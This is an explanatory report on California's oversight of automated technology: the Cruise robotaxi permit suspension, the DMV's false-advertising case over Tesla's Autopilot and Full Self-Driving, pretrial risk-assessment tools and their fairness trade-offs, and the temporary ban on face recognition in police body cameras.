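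The DMV based its grounds concerning the company on the October 3 meeting. It relied on the rule against misrepresenting the safety of the technology for the deployment permit and, in the second order, cited the broader rule on any "act or omission" that made testing an unreasonable risk for the testing permit. In both orders, the department said that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement and that this had hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe. The department said it had learned of the movement only from another government agency, which it did not name.

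Cruise might have argued that not mentioning part of a video was not misrepresentation, especially if the full video had played. The DMV could suspend the deployment permit either way, because the car's behavior was a separate ground. It is less clear why the danger justified immediate suspension on October 24 but not on October 13, when the department received the full video. The department was still questioning Cruise about the car's movement on October 16.

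The suspension had no set end date, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Under the CPUC's rules, Cruise also automatically lost its authority to run paid driverless rides while the suspension lasted. Cruise could still test cars with a person at the wheel. Fortune (2023) reported that within days Cruise also paused its driverless cars in every other city, saying it wanted to "rebuild public trust".

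### The price

In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The updated software would have kept the car still after the October 2 collision. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. In December the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

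The official penalties came in 2024:

- *CPUC, June: $112,500.* Cruise had faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). The final amount works out at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that the commission said Cruise had withheld information.
- *NHTSA, September: $1.5 million.* In a consent order over the incomplete crash reports, Cruise also agreed to a plan for better reporting and to closer supervision.
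- *Justice Department, November: $500,000.* Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years and drop it if Cruise kept to the terms.

Cruise's admission to the Justice Department is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, though the law firm had said its conclusions were based on the evidence reviewed so far. Cruise also settled with the injured woman, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million, several times the total of the three official penalties.

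On December 10, 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company since 2016. It moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars. Cruise had restarted some testing with human drivers but had not regained its driverless permits in California. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had surely made both problems worse, because Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco while Cruise could not.

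### Did the permit system work?

In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu praised the suspension and repeated the city's request that the CPUC reverse its August decision. These positions were consistent because the permit system had stopped a dangerous fleet, but the state had let that fleet expand before it had good evidence about how the cars behaved.

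The best evidence in the system's favor is how quickly it worked once the DMV acted. The DMV ended Cruise's driverless service in California on the day it issued the orders, without first having to win in court. NHTSA had opened an investigation on October 16, but Cruise's cars could stay on the road while it continued. The FTC settled its case against Rite Aid more than three years after the company had stopped using face recognition. The DMV's power to suspend also gave companies a much stronger reason to be candid than the fines did. The three official penalties totaled about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02 percent of what General Motors had spent on Cruise.

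But Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road with the same software fault for three weeks after the collision. On October 3 its engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare "edge case". He may have been right about how rare it was, but the DMV could not question the decision because it did not know the car had dragged anyone.

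The gap in the DMV's reporting rules contributed to this. Because the car was operating under a deployment permit, Cruise filed only an insurance form with no space for a description. The department had to rely on what the company chose to show it at a meeting and on what other agencies passed on. Its power to stop the fleet worked well, but it had no dependable way of learning when to use that power.

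The permit reviews had not caught the fault either. An unusual collision, a poor lidar view and a map error together produced the second movement, so an ordinary driving test would probably have missed the fault. Prompt and complete crash reports are therefore more important, because some faults will appear only after the public is using the cars.

The DMV's 2026 rules close the reporting gap and allow penalties short of suspension, but the company involved still writes the crash report. NHTSA had already required Cruise to describe what happened after the impact, yet Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports.

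## Tesla: when a driver-assistance system is called "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla has sold driver-assistance software under the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. Both systems require a driver to watch the road constantly, which makes them level 2 on the SAE scale, so Tesla did not need an autonomous vehicle permit to put them in customers' cars. The California DMV instead challenged Tesla's advertising, opening an investigation in May 2021 and ruling against the company in December 2025. Two months later, Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it paid no fine.

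### Too limited to need a permit

California's definition of an autonomous vehicle depends on what the technology can do without supervision. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla said its software did not qualify. The system might fail to recognize or respond to things such as emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads, according to TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. The DMV accepted that these weaknesses meant a driver had to supervise, so the software remained outside the permit program.

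Fortune (2021) reported that customers could pay $10,000 for Tesla's Full Self-Driving in 2021, and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said he expected the cars to drive themselves more safely than humans that year. But Tesla also wrote on its website that the current features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' notes of a call that March, Tesla's head of Autopilot software told officials that a tweet by Musk did "not match engineering reality".

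If a Waymo test driver in San Francisco grabbed the wheel in 2022 to avoid a cyclist, Waymo had to report the takeover to the DMV, along with the miles its car had driven. Tesla did not have to report either when a customer using Full Self-Driving did the same, and the customer needed no special training. Tesla held a permit for testing with drivers, but it reported only 562 autonomous miles from 2016 to 2019 and none in the next few years, while thousands of customers used Full Self-Driving on public roads. Federal officials at least learned of serious crashes, because NHTSA's reporting order covers level 2 systems.

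Some critics, including the safety engineer Philip Koopman, thought the DMV had misclassified the system. They argued that Tesla was trying to build a car that drove itself and that its customers were in effect the test drivers. The DMV had rejected a similar excuse from Uber in 2016. Tesla's best reply is that it sold a driver aid people could already use, whereas Uber was testing a car that would be useful only once it needed no driver. But this distinction depends on what a company says it is building, and Tesla told the public and the DMV different things. The DMV said in early 2022 that it was reconsidering the classification. In December 2025 it still maintained that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

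### Did the names matter?

By June 2022 NHTSA had 42 open crash investigations involving level 2 systems, and 35 of them involved Teslas, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1398 (Gonzalez)* (2022). Those counts are not crash rates, since Tesla also had a great many such cars on the road. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes. Its head, Jennifer Homendy, blamed the branding, saying people paid more attention to a name than to warnings or manuals.

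Surveys provide decent evidence for her view. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, asked drivers about several systems, giving only their names. About 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with at most a third for any other name. In a 2018 survey by the motoring organization AAA, 40 percent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive the car by themselves. Waymo stopped calling its technology "self-driving" in January 2021, partly because it thought Tesla had confused people about the term.

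A more accurate name might not have solved the safety problem. In 2012 Google let employees commute in a prototype, warned them to pay attention the whole time and filmed them. Some turned away from the wheel anyway, one of them to look for a phone charger. They knew what they were driving, but they stopped paying attention because the car usually worked. In a Virginia Tech study of 12 drivers using a system that steered and braked for them, the drivers looked away from the road about a third of the time. The researchers had supplied DVDs and reading material, which must have raised the figure.

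Critics had first taken the issue to the FTC. In 2018, two consumer groups asked it to investigate Tesla's Autopilot advertising, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey did the same in 2021, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1398 (Gonzalez)* (2022). The FTC did not announce a case.

### The DMV's accusations

On July 28, 2022, the DMV filed two accusations, one against Tesla's license to manufacture cars and one against its license to sell them. California forbids license holders to make untrue or misleading statements in advertising, and a DMV regulation forbids them to advertise a car as autonomous if it does not meet the legal definition. Tesla had avoided the permit rules by saying that its cars were not autonomous, and the DMV could now use that statement to argue that Tesla could not advertise them as autonomous.

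The DMV objected to the product names and to descriptions on Tesla's website. In one description, Tesla said it had designed the system to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In another, quoted in Government Technology's *California DMV goes after Tesla over self-driving claims*, it told customers they would only need to "get in and tell your car where to go". The DMV knew about the warnings elsewhere on the site but said such a disclaimer "does not cure the violation", according to CleanTechnica's *Autopilot & Full Self Driving* (2022).

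The DMV asked for Tesla's licenses to be suspended or revoked and for Tesla to pay restitution to people who had lost money. It amended its complaint in November 2023, and the case did not reach a full hearing until July 2025.

### A law about names

State Senator Lena Gonzalez, who chaired the Senate's transportation committee, had grown frustrated with the DMV's slow progress, according to IoT World Today's *California Passes Bill Targeting Tesla's 'Full Self Driving' Feature* (2022). Her bill, SB 1398, passed the Senate by 31 votes to none, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 13, 2022. It has two main parts:

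- When a dealer or manufacturer delivers a new car with level 2 automation, or adds such a feature through a software update, it must give the owner a separate notice that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limits.
- It may not name the feature, or describe it in marketing materials, in language that would "lead a reasonable person to believe" that the car can function as an autonomous vehicle.

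Gonzalez's original bill also covered simpler aids such as blind spot monitoring, and it banned language implying any function that a feature lacked. Under the final version, a company can exaggerate how well its car stays in its lane without breaking this particular law, as long as nobody would conclude that the car drives itself.

Like the FTC's deception test, SB 1398 relies on what a reasonable person would believe, but the state does not have to show that the claim mattered to buyers. California can also suspend a carmaker's license to sell cars, which the FTC cannot do.

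Supporters said the bill filled a gap because the DMV reviewed how companies described fully automated systems but not partial ones. Tesla opposed it as "a vague solution to an undefined problem" and pointed out that the DMV already had broad power over advertising. Tesla was right about that power, since the DMV eventually won its case over statements Tesla had made before SB 1398 took effect. Government Technology expected the new law to effectively ban Tesla from advertising its cars as "Full Self-Driving" from 2023, but Tesla kept the name throughout that year. The legislature had left enforcement to the DMV, whose slowness had prompted the bill.

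### Tesla's defenses

Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge at a state office separate from the DMV, heard the case over five days in July 2025. Her role was to propose a decision that the DMV could adopt or change. She considered Tesla's marketing and surveys of people who had seen it. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* describes her findings in detail.

Tesla relied most heavily on its warnings. Its lawyer said the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars needed supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla had also long compared "Autopilot" to the system in an airplane, which still needs a pilot. Cox accepted that the name was not plainly false, but she thought a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car did not need constant attention. She described the name as part of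 a tradition of using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping some deniability.

Tesla also argued that "no reasonable person" would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. Cox called the name "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla's argument was awkward because customers were paying thousands of dollars for a product with that name, and Musk kept telling them the name would soon be accurate.

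Tesla made the related argument that it had been describing the future. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers said that full self-driving "capabilities" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Cox let the case go ahead, and in her 2025 decision she rejected the argument because Tesla had written in the present tense. Tesla had also suggested that only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy.

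Tesla's argument about delay was stronger. The DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 without objecting, and Tesla said it had relied on the department's "implicit approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Cox found violations anyway, so she evidently did not think this excused the company. The delay would be a good reason not to punish Tesla heavily for the early years, but it is a poor reason to let the company keep misleading new customers, who had no part in any approval.

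Finally, Tesla argued that the state's advertising rules restricted truthful speech protected by the First Amendment. Electrek reports no separate response from Cox. Her findings leave this defense with little support, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A California agency also generally cannot refuse to enforce a state statute on constitutional grounds, so Tesla would have had to win this argument in court.

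### Thirty days, then sixty

In her proposed decision of November 20, 2025, Cox recommended suspending both licenses for 30 days. Tesla called such a penalty "draconian", but Cox saw no reason to believe that Tesla would stop without one. She thought changing the wording again would not burden Tesla, since it had already done so more than once.

Cox refused restitution because the DMV had not established a measurable financial loss. Buyers had paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for Full Self-Driving, but they got software that could steer, change lanes and stop at traffic lights. To calculate a refund, she would have had to estimate how much less each buyer would have paid for the same software under an accurate name.

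The DMV adopted her findings on December 16 but softened the penalty, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license, so the company's Fremont factory would not have to close. The factory builds about half a million cars a year, so a 30-day closure would have cut production by roughly 41,000 cars and idled many of its 20,000 or so workers. The DMV gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, said he wanted to give the company "one more chance".

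On February 17, 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep both licenses. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" while the case was pending.

The result is slightly odd, because Tesla had to give up "Autopilot", which Cox considered ambiguous, but kept "Full Self-Driving", which she considered false. It now adds "Supervised" to the name, where buyers can hardly miss it, so the word works better than a warning further down the page. But "Supervised" also contradicts the words before it, which was the DMV's original complaint about the disclaimers. Electrek noted in December 2025 that Tesla was also claiming to run "robotaxis" in California, although the cars still needed a driver.

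Tesla complied with the decision. But in a complaint dated February 13, it asked a state court to overturn the finding, saying the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

### The cost of waiting

The DMV took more than three and a half years after its accusations to get Tesla to change how it used "Autopilot". It had suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the collision in San Francisco. Some of the difference is justified, because a misleading name is rarely as urgent as a car that drags a pedestrian, and Tesla was entitled to a hearing before it lost a license. But Tesla kept selling the software in the meantime and had to change only its marketing. A company that expected this outcome would have had little financial reason to choose a more modest name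 in 2016.

The DMV's accusations may have had some effect before the decision, since Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name while they were pending. But Tesla was also under pressure from NHTSA and its own customers, so the change can't be credited to the DMV alone. Winning the case also didn't give the department the information it would have had under a testing permit, such as how often drivers had to take over.

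Buyers who want their money back have to sue for it themselves. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, a federal appeals court ruled that one group of buyers could not sue as a class because they had not proved that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

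## Risk scores in place of cash bail

In 2018 California's legislature voted to abolish cash bail and have courts use risk scores to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Voters rejected the law in November 2020, before it took effect. More courts adopted the scores anyway, and by 2025 all 58 of the state's trial courts used them alongside cash bail. The main law on risk-scoring tools, SB 36 of 2019, regulates software that public agencies use.

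Bail is money or a bond that a defendant puts up to get out of jail until the case ends. Most Californians who post bail pay a bail company a premium, typically 10 percent of the total, which the company keeps even if prosecutors never file charges. Someone with bail of $20,000 therefore loses $2,000, and someone who can't raise that much often stays in jail. The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, cites research by Megan Stevenson in its *Pretrial Pilot Program* (2023). She found that detention before trial made a conviction 13 percent more likely, mostly because more defendants pleaded guilty.

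### From an arrest record to a score

A pretrial risk assessment tool estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date or get arrested again if released before trial. The most common tool in California is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the foundation of Texas philanthropists Laura and John Arnold. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and record, but not race or gender. Staff can complete it without an interview and calculate the scores on paper.

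Police have arrested Ray, an imaginary 22-year-old defendant, for stealing a car. He is already awaiting trial for shoplifting, has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and missed a court date last year. The PSA adds up his points separately for three outcomes.

| Fact about Ray | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is under 23 | not counted | 2 | not counted |
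| He has another case pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| He has a misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He missed one court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not counted |
| He has no violent charge, no felony or violent conviction and no past jail sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | Level 4 of 6 | Level 5 of 6 | No flag |

The PSA groups the points into levels, and a defendant needs at least four points for the violence flag. If Ray had been 23, he would have had five points for risk of a new arrest and been at level 4. In the counties that took part in a state pilot program from 2019, 62 percent of people released at level 5 had a new arrest before their case ended, compared with 50 percent at level 4.

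These percentages count any arrest, however minor. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) reported that 32 to 38 percent of released people had a new arrest, depending on the tool, but only 12 to 18 percent had one that led to recorded charges, though the records of charges were incomplete. About 9 to 11 percent had a new arrest for a violent offense.

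Many counties have a "release conditions framework", which turns the levels into a recommendation, such as release with regular check-ins or an ankle monitor. Each county writes its own, so the same scores could get Ray different recommendations in two counties. Some probation departments pass on the scores without a recommendation. A judge can disagree with the scores or the recommendation.

### What SB 10 would have changed

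The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018), which Governor Jerry Brown signed that August, would have repealed the state's bail laws on October 1, 2019. Jails would have released most people arrested for misdemeanors within 12 hours, without a risk score. Court employees or a public agency under contract, which the bill called "Pretrial Assessment Services", would have scored everyone else. Each court would have chosen its scoring tool from a list kept by the Judicial Council.

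| Risk level | Definition in SB 10 | What would happen before the first court appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "Minimal" risk | Assessment staff had to release the person, normally within 24 hours |
| Medium | "Moderate" risk | Staff released or held the person under a rule written by the local court |
| High | "Significant" risk | The person stayed in jail, and even a judge could not order an early release |

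The legislature attached no percentages to these words, so whoever set the line between "moderate" and "significant" would also have determined how many people spent those first days in jail.

There was also a long list of people whom staff could not release whatever their score, including anyone with a case pending. Ray would have been on it. A judge could still have released him early, unless his court treated level 5 as high risk.

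Judges had much more discretion from arraignment, the first court appearance, but they had to release the defendant without any payment unless the prosecutor asked for detention. They could not start a detention hearing themselves, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Summary of Release and Detention Process Under SB 10 (Bail Reform Legislation)* (2018). If the prosecutor asked for detention, a judge would normally hold a hearing within three court days. The judge could order detention until trial only on clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public or bring the defendant back to court.

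While the hearing was pending, judges had to give "significant weight" to the staff's assessment. At the hearing, the staff's recommendation was one of eight listed factors. A violent charge was enough to create a presumption in favor of detention, but a high score did so only with another circumstance, such as a recent conviction for a serious felony.

SB 10 gave the risk score the most power in the first day or two after an arrest. A case can take months, but a person can lose a job after even a day or two in jail.

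### Proposition 25

State Senator Robert Hertzberg, who wrote the bill, added the court-run risk tools in August 2018, the month the bill passed. His amendments also took away early release for people the tools rated high risk, Courthouse News reported. The American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliates then withdrew their support.

The bail industry, which would have lost its business in the state, gathered signatures for a referendum. This put the law on hold, as the Public Policy Institute of California's *Reforming Pretrial Justice in California* (2020) explains. On November 3, 2020, about 56 percent of voters voted no on Proposition 25, which would have let SB 10 take effect.

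Governor Newsom and the state Democratic Party had campaigned for the law, and John Arnold was one of the campaign's main donors. Human Rights Watch and the president of the state's NAACP sided with the bail companies. Human Rights Watch also wanted to end cash bail, but it thought that the tools would carry the racial bias of past policing into decisions about jail, and that SB 10 gave judges too much power to detain people. Other civil rights groups had raised related objections to the Judicial Council's draft court rules for SB 10, arguing in Koepke's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* that the rules on risk scores needed significant changes to be constitutionally defensible.

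The vote is poor evidence of what Californians thought about algorithms, because a bail agent and a civil rights lawyer could both vote no for nearly opposite reasons. The result also gave the civil rights groups little of what they wanted, because it preserved cash bail and left counties free to keep using risk scores.

### The rules in SB 36

Hertzberg had meanwhile written a second law, which did take effect. The California Legislature's *SB 36* (2019) does not make any county use a risk tool, but it puts two main duties on the local agencies that do:

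- They must validate the tool at least once every three years, using their own recent data or, if they have none, data from a similar California county.
- They must publish every item in the tool, the points and weights for each, and the validation studies.

To "validate" a tool is to measure how accurately it predicts missed court dates and new offenses, and to check for any "disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity. The publication duty also bars agencies from choosing a tool whose maker insists on keeping the scoring secret.

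The Judicial Council must list the agencies that comply and publish data every year. The data must include release rates by race and gender, how many people at each risk level returned to court or faced new charges, and how often judges departed from recommendations. The council also had until July 2022 to issue a report recommending ways to reduce bias. It first published that report in January 2023, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*.

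SB 36 sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on bias. A county could publish a study showing that its tool was badly biased and still keep using the tool.

The annual reports also cover much less than the legislature asked for, because the duty to supply data depends on funding. The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024) covers only the 17 courts from the pilot program. Four of them had stopped sending records of individual cases, and Los Angeles had stopped in January 2023 while it upgraded its computers. About two thirds of cases had no ZIP code, so the council could not report results by neighborhood.

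### How accurate the tools are

The council's 2021 validation began with about 134,000 scored bookings but could use only 23,353 of them, because the person had to have left jail before trial and the case had to have ended. Nearly 90% of the PSA cases came from Los Angeles.

The council measured accuracy mainly by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen released person who had a new arrest a higher score than a randomly chosen released person who did not, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1.

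On a scale common in criminal justice research, the PSA was "excellent" at predicting new arrests, "good" for missed court dates and "fair" for violent arrests. These labels are generous, since "fair" starts at 0.55 and "excellent" at 0.71. Given pairs of defendants in which one was rearrested and the other was not, a tool scoring 0.71 ranks 29 of every 100 pairs wrongly. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2021), which promotes the PSA, cites a study of nearly 50,000 cases in Lucas County, Ohio, where all three PSA scales scored above 0.60.

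The council's 2023 report shows, for each risk level, what share of released people were arrested again. ORAS is a tool from Ohio, and the VPRAI and its revised version, the VPRAI-R, are from Virginia.

| Risk level | PSA | ORAS | VPRAI | VPRAI-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| 2 | 26% | 36% | 12% | 36% |
| 3 | 39% | 68% | 21% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | no such level | 43% | 62% |
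| 5 | 62% | no such level | 70% | 75% |
| 6 | 72% | no such level | no such level | 79% |

All four tools clearly separate people at the top of the scale from people at the bottom. But "level 3" meant a 21 percent chance of arrest under one tool and a 68 percent chance under another, so a judge who moves between counties has to relearn what each level means. Under the VPRAI, people in the lowest level were also more likely to be arrested than people in the next level up.

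The council also found that, at the middle and higher PSA levels, Black people had fewer new arrests than white or Hispanic people with the same score, so the tool overstated their risk in comparison. Women had fewer new arrests than men with the same score. For violent arrests, however, one statistical test showed that Black and Hispanic people were more likely to have one than white people with the same PSA result, though the council's charts showed no clear difference. The racial difference in new arrests appeared in one large county but not in another.

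### Two ways to be fair

The PSA's developers could try to correct these differences by changing the points until each score meant the same risk in every group, which statisticians call "calibration". But even a perfectly calibrated tool can wrongly flag people in one group more often than people in another.

Imagine two groups of 1,000 released people and a tool that gives only two scores, high and low. In both groups, 60 percent of people with a high score are arrested again, compared with 20 percent of people with a low score.

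| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 | 200 |
| High score, new arrest | 300 | 120 |
| Low score | 500 | 800 |
| Low score, new arrest | 100 | 160 |
| No new arrest, whatever the score | 600 | 720 |
| No new arrest, but a high score | 200 | 80 |

In Group A, 200 of the 600 people who were not arrested again had a high score, or 33 percent. In Group B, it was 80 of 720, or 11 percent. Among people with no new arrest, those in Group A were three times as likely to have a high score, although a high score meant the same chance of a new arrest in both groups. The tool made the opposite mistake more often in Group B, where it gave a low score to 57 percent of the people who were arrested again, compared with 25 percent in Group A.

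This happens because the groups have different overall arrest rates, 40 percent in Group A and 28 percent in Group B. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula that connects the quantities:

share wrongly flagged = b/(1 − b) × (1 − h)/h × c

Here b is the group's overall arrest rate, h is the share of high scorers who have a new arrest, and c is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had scored high. For Group A, the formula gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33 percent. If h is the same for both groups but b is not, the wrongly flagged shares can match only if c is lower for Group A, meaning the tool identifies a smaller share of that group's future arrests.

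A court could get Group A's share down to 11 percent by randomly changing two thirds of the group's high scores to low ones. But then 36 percent of Group A's low scorers would have a new arrest, against 20 percent of Group B's, so a low score would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. No tool can be calibrated and also make each kind of error at the same rate in both groups, unless the groups have equal arrest rates or the tool predicts perfectly. This conflict became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for courts, prisons and parole boards.

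SB 36 requires agencies to measure "bias" but does not specify which of these meanings to use. The council's validation compared AUCs and outcomes at the same score, so it mostly tested ranking and calibration. It did not compare how often the tools wrongly flagged each group. That focus is reasonable for a judge, who needs a score of 5 to mean the same thing for every defendant, but a defendant who would have caused no trouble has more reason to care about the chance of a wrongly high score. More validation cannot settle whether the law should favor the judge's concern or the defendant's.

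### Scores or a judge's instinct

The main argument for the tools is that judges also predict what defendants will do, often in a few minutes and without ever learning whether they were right. The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) cites research showing that validated tools can predict risk better than unaided human judgment. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City records that an algorithm could have jailed up to 42 percent fewer defendants without more of them missing court. Ray's lawyer can also check his points and correct a mistake in his record, which is harder to do with a judge's hunch.

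But Kleinberg's team simulated replacing judges with an algorithm more complex than the PSA. In practice, judges can ignore a score. Stevenson studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider one. Releases rose at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits, and the law did not reduce missed court dates or new arrests.

California's pilot program had better results. The council linked it to increases of 8.8 percent in felony releases and 5.7 percent in misdemeanor releases, while new arrests fell slightly among the people released. For misdemeanors, releases of Black defendants rose by 9 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for white defendants. Missed court dates fell for misdemeanors but rose by 2.5 percent for felonies. However, the program also paid for services such as text-message reminders of court dates, and the pandemic changed both arrests and releases,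 so the scores may explain only part of these results.

Critics' more basic objection is that the tools predict arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on what people do. If people in two neighborhoods shoplift equally often but police make twice as many arrests in one, its residents will tend to get higher scores. Ray's pending shoplifting charge adds three points to his new-arrest score, though he has not been convicted. A validation study will not reveal the problem if it also uses arrests to judge whether the scores were right. The studies also leave out people who stayed in jail, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

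The evidence supports using a score as a check on a judge's first impression, especially to find low-risk people who could go home. The case for using a score to keep someone in jail for public safety is much weaker, because the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is worst at predicting violence.

### What remains in force

SB 36 and cash bail are both still in effect. According to the Judicial Council's April 2026 report, 37 counties used or were switching to the PSA, ten used ORAS, ten used a version of the VPRAI, and one used a California tool called the CAPA-R. The counties' agencies produced 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025. Outside Los Angeles, which did not supply data, about 82,000 people got out on bail that year, while judges released about 67,000 on a promise to return or with monitoring. The state has budgeted $68.95 million for pretrial release programs in 2026–27, according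 to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release Program Supplemental Allocations for Fiscal Year 2026–27* (2026).

The courts have since taken up part of what SB 10 tried to do. In 2021 the California Supreme Court ruled in *In re Humphrey* that judges could not use bail to detain people simply because they were poor. On April 30, 2026, Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero (2026) wrote the court's unanimous opinion in *In re Kowalczyk*, the case of a man jailed over an attempt to buy a cheeseburger with other people's credit cards. Under the ruling, judges may deny bail only in narrow categories set out in the state constitution, and generally may not set it higher than a defendant can afford, according to Davis Vanguard's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Limits on Bail, Reaffirms Right to Pretrial Release* (2026).

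It is unclear how much this will change. A 2024 report from UCLA's law school found no evidence that *Humphrey* had reduced bail amounts or the number of people in jail before trial (The Marshall Project, 2026). But if judges stop using unaffordable bail to keep people in jail, they will have to decide more openly who is too dangerous to release, and they will probably rely more on risk scores.

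## California's temporary ban on face recognition in police body cameras

From January 2020 to January 2023, California law barred state and local police from using face recognition on body camera footage. Phil Ting, a Democratic assemblymember from San Francisco, wrote the ban, AB 1215. He feared that cameras meant to hold officers accountable would be used to identify everyone the officers passed. In the year it passed AB 1215, the legislature also let counties keep using risk scores for defendants if they tested the scores. AB 1215 gave police no such option, but it was temporary, and lawmakers never agreed on a replacement.

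### What police could not do

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019) forbade officers to install, activate or use a "biometric surveillance system" in connection with an officer camera or its data. This ruled out both live scanning and later searches of a recording. It also banned software that recognizes people by other traits, such as their voice, or uses such traits to judge someone's mood or dangerousness.

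The ban applied to police departments, sheriffs, district attorneys, probation departments, school and campus police, the highway patrol and the state Department of Justice, but not to federal agencies. It defined an "officer camera" as a body camera or similar device that an officer wore or carried. Ting said in 2019 that no officers in California were using face recognition in body cameras, according to SouthGATV's *California lawmakers ban facial-recognition software from police body cams*. But the definition also covered phones and tablets, which police in San Diego County had been using to photograph people and look up their faces. They ended that program when the ban took effect.

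Suppose a man robs a shop in Fresno and runs past an arriving officer, and both the shop's security camera and the officer's body camera record his face. Under AB 1215, police could use face recognition to compare the shop's picture with their arrest photographs, but they could not search the officer's picture this way or ask another police force or a private company to do it for them. They could use software to blur faces in the body camera recording before releasing it. An officer who lawfully detained the man could also check his fingerprints with a mobile scanner if he had no identification. Neither process could store biometric data.

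Anyone could sue an agency that broke the ban, but the act provided only for a court order to stop or a declaration that the agency had acted unlawfully, not for damages.

Most police use of face recognition remained legal because it relied on pictures that didn't come from body cameras. The Los Angeles police had used the technology nearly 30,000 times since 2009. A 2021 BuzzFeed investigation found that 140 state and local agencies in California had used or tried Clearview AI, which searches photos collected from the internet. Both figures appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023), an analysis of a later bill.

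### Matching lawmakers with arrest photographs

The best-known evidence came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which co-sponsored the bill. In 2018 its Northern California branch used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, and Ting cited the result at a Senate hearing in June 2019. That August the ACLU repeated the test on all 120 California legislators, again with 25,000 arrest photographs, according to Vice. The second test produced 26 false matches, including one for Ting.

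The ACLU had left the software at its default setting, which reported a match at 80 percent "confidence". KQED reported that Amazon had objected to this in 2018, saying 80 percent was fine for pictures of hot dogs or chairs but it advised police to use at least 95 percent. Amazon later raised its advice to 99 percent. Anderson reports in *New law bans Calif. cops from using facial recognition tech* that after the second test, Amazon accused the ACLU of "knowingly misusing and misrepresenting" the product.

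Amazon was right that the setting matters. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The percentage is easy to misread, since similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities of match", according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*. The ACLU's test shows what results a police department could get with the default setting, but not how often Rekognition would have been wrong at the setting Amazon recommended.

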